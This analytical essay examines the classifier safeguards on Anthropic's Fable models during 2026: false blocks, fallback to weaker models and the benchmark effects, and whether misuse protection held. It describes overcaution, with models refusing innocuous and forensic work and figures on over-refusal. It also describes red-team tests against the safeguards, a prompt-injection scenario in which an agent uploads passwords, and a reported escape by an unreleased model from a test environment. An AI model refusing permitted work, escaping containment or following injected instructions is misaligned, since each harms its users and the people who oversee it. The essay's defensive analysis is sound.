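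Reporting mixed runs separately can set aside most of the results, even when the fallback model did little of the work. When Anthropic tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on the program-rebuilding test ProgramBench, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs but under 1% of all turns.

### BridgeBench and the July classifier

When Fable 5 returned in July with its additional classifier, a project called BridgeMind reran its coding benchmark, BridgeBench. Its before-and-after scores seemed to show a collapse, as rentierdigital.xyz's *I Paid Premium Price for the Best AI Model on the Market* reports:

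| BridgeBench category | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 86.2 | 25.9 |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 73.6 | 38.4 |
| Resistance to hallucination (making things up) | 75.9 | 61.7 |

The debugging test had 12 TypeScript tasks. Three stayed with Fable 5. The other nine switched to Opus 4.8 and were scored zero regardless of what Opus produced.

These results support the claim that the new classifier interrupted most of BridgeMind's debugging tasks, but not that Fable 5 had become worse at debugging or that a user with a fallback would get code 70% worse. With only 12 tasks, the true share of similar tasks it would interrupt could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

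The published score of 25.9 is also slightly higher than expected. If each task is worth up to 100 points, three perfect results and nine zeros average 25.0. BridgeMind may have used a more complicated formula or given some credit for interrupted tasks.

Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, let Opus 4.8 finish the blocked tasks in its own comparison. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June on APEX-SWE, the company's software engineering test, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% after the model's return. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so Fable 5's lead over it fell by more than half, from 20.2 points to 9.5.

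Nearly all of the loss came from the half of the test that involved diagnosing faults from a running system's logs and measurements, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On tasks that involved connecting software services, the score fell by only two points. On Mercor's separate test of legal, banking and consulting work, it barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

Mercor's results are better evidence of what users lost because they include the work that Opus did. They still show a substantial drop in debugging, about 28%, compared with 70% on BridgeBench. The tasks differ, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

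The change that week was even smaller on Arena, where people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote them. Fable 5's coding rating fell by 18 points, according to rentierdigital.xyz. With a drop of that size, a model that used to win half of its comparisons would now win about 47%. Voters typically judge single answers, so this result may be weak evidence about long runs.

### How much weaker the replacement is

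An interruption can cost the user some of the stronger model's ability, some of the context it had built up, and some of the user's own time. Ability is the easiest to measure. These scores compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8:

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80% | 69.2% |
| FrontierCode, main set | 46.3% | 34.3% |
| FrontierCode, Diamond set | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| APEX-SWE, June | 65.5% | 45.3% |
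| Senior SWE-Bench, July | 29.1% | 25.0% |
| Every's codebase rewrite | 91 | 63 |

Senior SWE-Bench counts a solution only if it works and is well designed (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*). The last row comes from Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), in which an agent rewrites one crash-prone application from first principles. Two human senior engineers scored 89 and 96 on it. The benchmark covers a single project, and Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Opus, but the task resembles a long coding run more closely than a short bug fix does.

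The loss also depends on which classifier fires. Opus 5, which takes over after biology blocks, can match Fable. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Fable 5.1 on tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building web applications. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, the same accuracy as Opus 5.

Requests blocked for cybersecurity reasons still go to Opus 4.8, even when the run started on a newer model. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 at 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable 5 scored 42.0% on the same benchmark in Anthropic's tests, and Opus 4.8 scored lower than Fable 5 on every coding test in the table. Switching from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 could therefore reduce the success rate on this kind of work by more than 20 percentage points. That loss will grow if Anthropic keeps releasing stronger models without changing the fallback.

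The replacement model may also behave less carefully. Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 for harmful and unauthorised behaviour with the classifiers and fallbacks switched on. Falling back to older models, which behaved somewhat worse, caused minor declines on several measures. A pass rate wouldn't show an unauthorised step if the agent still finished the task.

### What the handover adds

Suppose S is the stronger model's pass rate on the affected tasks without an interruption, W is the weaker model's rate when it works alone from the start, and M is the rate for mixed runs. The total loss then has two parts:

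S − M = (S − W) + (W − M)

The loss depends on the difference in ability between the two models and on the effect of the handover, which can increase or reduce it. The weaker model may do better than it would have done alone if the stronger model has already made the hardest decisions, but it may do worse if it inherits half-changed files without the reasoning behind them.

On Agents' Last Exam, the mixed runs passed 17.6% of the time and Opus 4.8 alone passed 15.8%. These rates show no sign of a large loss from the handover, but they were measured on different sets of tasks. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 results suggest such a loss, but the sampling error is too large for us to be confident in it.

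A company with access to Mythos could measure the effect properly by saving copies of many harmless runs when Fable's classifier fires, then letting Mythos continue one copy of each and Opus another. Opus would also do the same tasks from the start. In a fourth group, Opus would get the saved run and written progress notes, to show how much of the missing context the notes can replace.

### The time of the person in charge

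These benchmarks don't measure the time people spend dealing with interruptions. If a run pauses at one in the morning and an engineer restarts it at eight, the run is delayed by seven hours, but the interruption takes perhaps only ten minutes of her time. With a fallback, the run continues overnight, but she may spend an hour reviewing the weaker model's work. A company that needs a fix by morning will prefer the fallback, but the pause may be better if there is no deadline.

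Pass rates also count a nearly finished task as a complete failure. On the current version of Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 completes 43.4% of the tasks, but its average score with partial credit is 71.6%, so many of the tasks it fails must be partly done. If an engineer can finish one in 20 minutes, she loses that much time to the interruption, but it could take her all day if she first has to work out which of the weaker model's changes to undo.

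## Can false blocks fall without letting more misuse through?

Between July and November 2026, Anthropic announced four changes to the classifiers on its Fable models. The July change increased false blocks, and the later ones reduced blocks considerably, according to the company's figures. The evidence that protection against misuse did not weaken is fairly good for the September release, Fable 5.1, and weaker for the others.

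### Three ways to block less

A company can reduce blocks in three ways, with different consequences for misuse:

- **Raise the threshold.** False blocks fall, but more misuse gets through.
- **Improve the classifier.** Better training moves harmless requests to lower scores and harmful ones to higher scores. False blocks can fall without any increase in missed misuse.
- **Change the policy.** The company permits work that it used to forbid. Blocks fall because the definition of misuse has changed, even if the classifier is no better at telling cases apart.

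Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 ordinary programming requests, 200 searches for flaws in source code, and 100 requests from attackers. The company starts with a policy against the searches. These invented numbers show what each change might do:

| | Before | Higher threshold | Better classifier | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests blocked | 100 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Source-code searches blocked | 180 | 140 | 180 | 20 |
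| Attacks blocked | 95 | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| **All blocks** | **375** | **260** | **315** | **215** |
| Fall in all blocks | – | 31% | 16% | 43% |

The better classifier is the only option that helps ordinary programmers without weakening protection, but it reduces total blocks the least. The new policy reduces them the most but doesn't help ordinary programmers, so a company could announce 43% fewer blocks without having made any progress on false blocks in everyday coding.

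Total blocks can also fall because users change their behaviour. Someone whose security work keeps triggering the classifier may take that work to another model, which lowers the block rate without any change to the safeguards.

To rule out these explanations, a company can run the old and new classifiers on the same requests, with separate results for harmless work, misuse and anything the policy newly permits. Anthropic has published parts of such a comparison:

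| Change | Effect on blocks | Evidence about protection | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: new cybersecurity classifier | More false blocks in routine coding; no figure | Over 99% of uses of one technique blocked; government testing | Stricter blocking |
| August: new biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A check that it still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research | Better classifier and a smaller safety margin |
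| September: Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Comparison with Fable 5 under automated attack; three outside testers | New policy and a better classifier |
| November: Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as robust as before | Better classifier, if robustness is unchanged |

### July: stricter blocking after Amazon's report

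Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the model's removal in June to an urgent report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique in the report and restored the model on July 1, less than three weeks after taking it offline.

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic said the researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". According to the Miami Herald, CAISI approved the new safeguards before the government lifted its export controls.

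CAISI's opinion is useful because it comes from outside the company. But it covers the old safeguards too, so it can't show how much protection the new classifier added.

The new classifier may have added little protection. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had in Amazon's report, including Opus 4.8, the fallback model for requests blocked on cybersecurity grounds. An attacker who triggers the new classifier may therefore get much the same answer from Opus, unless Opus's own safeguards stop the request.

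Still, one reason to block the technique was that an attacker might have used it to find flaws that only Fable could find. Blocking it also helped end the suspension. A programmer who lost debugging help in July was still better off than in late June, when the public couldn't use Fable at all.

Anthropic didn't publish how much more often the classifier would flag routine coding and debugging, but outside tests from that month suggest a considerable increase. Nine of BridgeMind's 12 debugging tasks switched to Opus, and Mercor's software engineering score for Fable fell by more than ten points.

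### August: most biology questions become allowed

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, which left a lot of room for improvement. After the August update, Anthropic measured about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. Users could now get Fable's help interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms or learning biology.

The rewritten rules, which internal and external experts had commented on, probably made the classifier better at distinguishing cases. The new rules also reduced the safety margin, since Anthropic had knowingly blocked most of these questions at launch.

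Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no catch rate for the old or the new version. Protection could have declined slightly without contradicting that wording.

The 85% isn't a good guide to what is possible in cybersecurity, where an administrator and an intruder may type exactly the same command. In biology, a question about a blood test looks very different from a request to modify a virus, so a classifier that blocks both is easy to improve.

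Legitimate biology research can also be hard to distinguish from misuse. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go from Fable to Opus 5, and Anthropic wrote in August that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. A programmer writing software for a genetics laboratory may therefore have gained much less from the update than a student with a homework question.

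### September: a new policy and a better classifier

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the new safeguards as a response to customer feedback. paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) reports that, at launch, Anthropic had counted 60% fewer false positives from its cybersecurity safeguards and expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session.

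These figures measure different things, because interventions include correct blocks as well as false ones. If interventions and false blocks both fell by about 60%, then correct blocks either were already rare in Claude Code or fell by a similar share. Anthropic's policy change could explain a fall in correct blocks, since Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities.

#### Did ordinary programmers benefit?

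In Anthropic's test on a separate sample of real traffic, Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive searches for vulnerabilities than Fable 5 did, and about as many as Opus 5 did at launch. Most of this improvement presumably comes from the new policy.

The more important result for ordinary programmers is the fall in blocks on secure coding, patching and defensive configuration. Anthropic had never intended to block this work, so permitting vulnerability searches can't directly explain the fall, but it may have helped indirectly. Under the old policy, the classifier had to distinguish debugging from searching for vulnerabilities, which is very similar. Now it mainly has to distinguish debugging from writing exploits, which is easier. Anthropic says the revised policy helped reduce false positives on harmless work.

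A looser threshold is a less likely explanation. Anthropic wrote that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

The change of classifier may also explain the surprisingly large gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A footnote quoted by paddo attributes the gap to "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards". If Anthropic ran the benchmark with an older classifier, the gap probably overstates how much performance users lost with the released version.

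#### Did more misuse get through?

Anthropic published more evidence on this for Fable 5.1 than it had for the biology update. It ran the classifiers on a set of harmful examples, and they "fully saturate" the test, meaning they flagged nearly all of them. A near-perfect result is reassuring about known kinds of misuse but is weak evidence about new ones.

A harder test used an automated attacker, a language model without safety restrictions that tried to get help with concrete attacks such as ransomware. The attacker could call the tested model up to 400 times per task and learned when the safeguards had blocked it. An automatic check then determined whether the attack worked. Anthropic ran the test eight times per model and found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5. This result is the most relevant to whether false blocks can fall without letting more misuse through, because the test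 used the same attacker against both models.

Three outside organisations also tested Fable 5.1:

| Tester | What it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, aimed at exploits for publicly known flaws | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
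| Gray Swan | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions from an automated attacker | Useful answers to two dual-use questions and to none of the harmful ones |

Trajectory Labs obtained working exploits in four sessions by combining Fable's output with that of a less capable model. Anthropic points out that the other model supplied the critical steps, and expects that less capable models could have produced similar results without Fable. That is plausible for well-known flaws, but it is not a measured result. Fable's classifiers can only check work that is sent to Fable.

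These outside results show that the safeguards were hard to defeat in September. They are weaker evidence that nothing had changed since June, because the published results don't include a side-by-side rate for Fable 5.

#### Is searching source code misuse?

The new policy lets more searches for vulnerabilities through, and some of them will come from attackers. Anthropic's argument that attackers often lack the source code is weaker for open-source software, because anyone can read it.

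Anthropic's capability tests provide another argument for the change. In one, the models had to find a flaw in open-source software and develop it towards an exploit, starting from roughly 830 entry points. The safeguards were off:

| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Targets with the highest exploit score | 17 | 13 | 4 |

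The models were about equally good at finding flaws, and Opus 5 already let everyone search source code for them. Allowing this on Fable 5.1 therefore gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 was much better at exploiting the flaws, and Fable still blocks exploitation.

Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's attacker could get Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in code files and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. The company doesn't count this as a failure because its policy now allows it. If Amazon's researchers were also working from source code, much of what Anthropic urgently blocked with July's classifier may have been permitted by September.

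### When a block makes an attack easier

Anthropic's September tests also showed one way that blocks can reduce security. The tests concerned prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will follow them. The user is innocent, and the agent has to resist the instructions.

When a classifier fires on the hidden text, Opus 4.8 takes over, and it is less resistant to this kind of attack than Fable 5.1. paddo collected the results from Anthropic's system card:

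| Test | Attacks that succeeded while Fable 5.1 answered | Attacks that succeeded after a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, standard attacker | 0 in 369 requests | Some requests fell back (95%); number of successes not given |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 0 in 2,826 requests | All the successful attacks |
| Operating a computer | At most 8 of 29 successes | 21 of 29 successes |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Opus, because the classifiers send it the requests that look most suspicious, and these may be the more dangerous attacks. To isolate the effect of the fallback, Anthropic would have to give the same attacks to Fable with the classifiers off.

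Even so, the results suggest that an extra block can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent on an overnight run reads a web page with a hidden instruction to upload the project's passwords. If a classifier mistakes the page for a cyberattack by the user, it moves the run to Opus, which is more likely than the original model to follow the hidden instruction. Avoiding the false block here would help the programmer and improve security.

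paddo concludes that the weakest part of the product is its safety mechanism. That goes too far as a judgement on the whole system, because the classifiers also stop people from using Fable to build attacks, which these tests didn't measure. The problem could also shrink if Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a more resistant fallback model, without any change to the classifiers.

### November: fewer blocks on a stronger model

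Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing across the Claude chat site, Claude Code and Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Pogorelec reports a fall of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If these two categories made up practically all the blocks, the three percentages imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity:

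0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 25% = 55%

All three percentages are rounded, so this share is only approximate.

The policy appears to have changed less this time, since Fable still blocks high-risk work such as penetration testing. The main remaining explanations are a better classifier or a higher threshold. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If so, a better classifier is the more likely explanation.

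Equal robustness doesn't necessarily mean equal risk, though. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past the classifiers on both models, the attacker who succeeds with Fable 5.2 gets help from a more capable model. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in a statement quoted by Pogorelec that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox. To keep the expected harm constant, the safeguards would have to become more robust as the model improves.

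The September argument that letting Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws was low-risk depended partly on the model being no better at finding them than Opus 5. Mozilla's experience suggests that Fable 5.2 may be better than Opus 5.

If cybersecurity blocks fell by 60% in September and by another 60% in November, 16% of the original number would remain. However, Anthropic's two figures may not be comparable, because the September figure measures interventions per session and the November figure measures blocks.

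Long runs would still risk being falsely blocked. If the starting rate were, hypothetically, one false block per 1,000 requests, the two reductions would lower it to 0.16 per 1,000. The chance of at least one false block in a run of 2,000 requests would then fall from 86% to 27%, assuming blocks were spread evenly across projects.

### OpenAI also started with a wide margin

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and OpenAI announced that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest level on its cybersecurity risk scale. OpenAI said it would restrict Astra's most advanced abilities. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt* that the two companies drew opposite conclusions from the same capability.

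OpenAI's and Anthropic's strategies look more alike over a longer period. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and planned to adjust them later. Anthropic had taken the same approach in June, so by September it was three months further along. According to SC Media, Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards in June as "still stricter than would be ideal".

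In June, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team of offensive security researchers at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media.

OpenAI gave some evidence that its stricter approach reduces misuse. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests before any classifier checked them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement gave no matching figure for harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether Astra also refused more of those.

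A wide margin also didn't prevent a delay. OpenAI had already held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It planned to allow advanced cybersecurity work first for a small group of testers, then for approved defenders.

### The case for a wide margin

The companies mainly argue that a rare case of misuse could do enormous damage. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If that is right, lowering the catch rate from 99% to 98% would double the number of successful attempts. Many programmers losing a few hours each is more certain but much less serious.

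This argument is stronger for biology than for cybersecurity, because software vendors can repair a flaw after an attack and many attackers already have other tools. But an attack on a hospital or power grid can also kill people, and Anthropic's strictest rules cover such targets.

The companies also argue that a wide margin gets a model to the public sooner. The dates support Anthropic's estimate of a delay of weeks or months for biology, since the improved classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. The public could use Fable for about 40 of those days, excluding the suspension in June. If Anthropic had waited for the improved classifier, even programmers with no interest in biology would have lost that access.

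Even a user whose requests were blocked didn't necessarily lose much from the early release, because she got an answer from an Opus model, which she would have used anyway if Fable hadn't been available. Her main loss was the disruption of an unexpected switch. She could avoid that by choosing Opus from the start, if she knew which work would be blocked.

The argument applies mainly to the first months, when the realistic alternative was no release. Once a company knows how to build a more precise classifier, an unnecessarily wide margin no longer gives anyone earlier access. Its remaining benefit is protection against undiscovered techniques, and outsiders can't easily judge how wide the margin has to be for that.

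### Defenders who were blocked during an attack

The strongest complaint comes from people who needed a model's help while they were under attack. Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, calls the harm to them a "safety penalty". *The safety penalty* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face's production systems.

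When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual cloud-based model refused the forensic request, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco writes that this delayed the response, but doesn't say by how much. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and he argues that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly.

His account is second-hand and leaves out the first model's provider. It's also unclear whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself refused. A better classifier wouldn't help if the model has learned to refuse.

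The episode still illustrates a weakness. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis among the harmless uses that Fable's classifiers should allow. But a log from a real attack contains the attacker's commands and perhaps parts of the malware, so a classifier may rate it as more dangerous than the average request from a criminal. Defenders are therefore most likely to trigger a false block while responding to an attack, when they have the least time to deal with one.

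Bianco adds that safeguards on commercial models can slow down defenders without slowing attackers, who can download a model with few restrictions and run it themselves. He reports that state-sponsored groups did so after providers had banned them.

#### How much better are the guarded models?

The strength of this argument depends on how much more capable guarded commercial models are than open ones. Bianco believes that open models have closed most of the gap. If so, the safeguards deny attackers very little. But defenders who are blocked and switch to an open model also lose little beyond the time it takes to switch.

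If the difference is large, a false block deprives defenders of something valuable, but the safeguards also keep something equally valuable from attackers. The state-sponsored groups that moved to open models may have ended up with worse tools, which is part of what the providers wanted.

The difference also varies with the task. Two security companies found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, so blocking this work would hinder defenders without depriving attackers of much. Models differ more at writing exploits, at least within Anthropic's own range. In Anthropic's test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test didn't include open models, but it shows that a stronger model can give attackers a large advantage at this task.

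This supports Anthropic's decision in September to allow more searches for flaws while still blocking exploits. It also suggests that blocking the reading of attack logs does more harm than good. It is hard to build a classifier that recognises an exploit in a log as evidence but still blocks requests for a new one.

#### Verified access in an emergency

The companies have responded to defenders by offering verified access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that do cybersecurity work to Mythos 5.2. In principle, this removes the trade-off between false blocks and misuse for approved users, because the company no longer has to guess their intentions from the text.

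The programme was less useful when Fable 5.1 came out, because it didn't yet include Mythos and Anthropic recommended the less capable Opus 5 for security work that Fable wouldn't do. paddo quotes a commenter who claimed to be in the programme and still found Fable unusable for writing rules that detect attacks. This is one anonymous report from before Anthropic added Mythos, but it fits the company's advice not to use Fable for such work.

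Verified access has to be in place before an attack, because intruders can do a lot of damage even in the two days that Anthropic aims to take over approval. A firm that responds to incidents at other companies waits longer, because it needs a further approval to work on clients' systems. Some small teams may not know they need access until something goes wrong.

Verification also creates a new risk for the provider, because an attacker who takes over an approved account gets the stronger model with fewer restrictions. This is a good reason for the strict login rules, but those rules are part of the burden defenders complain about.

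Bianco recommends that organisations monitor how often their current model refuses requests, and either keep a second model ready or choose one that won't refuse their work. A security team could check for refusals before an emergency by giving the model the logs from an old incident and asking it to reconstruct the attack. If a classifier blocks the test, the team has time to apply for access, report the mistake or set up another model.
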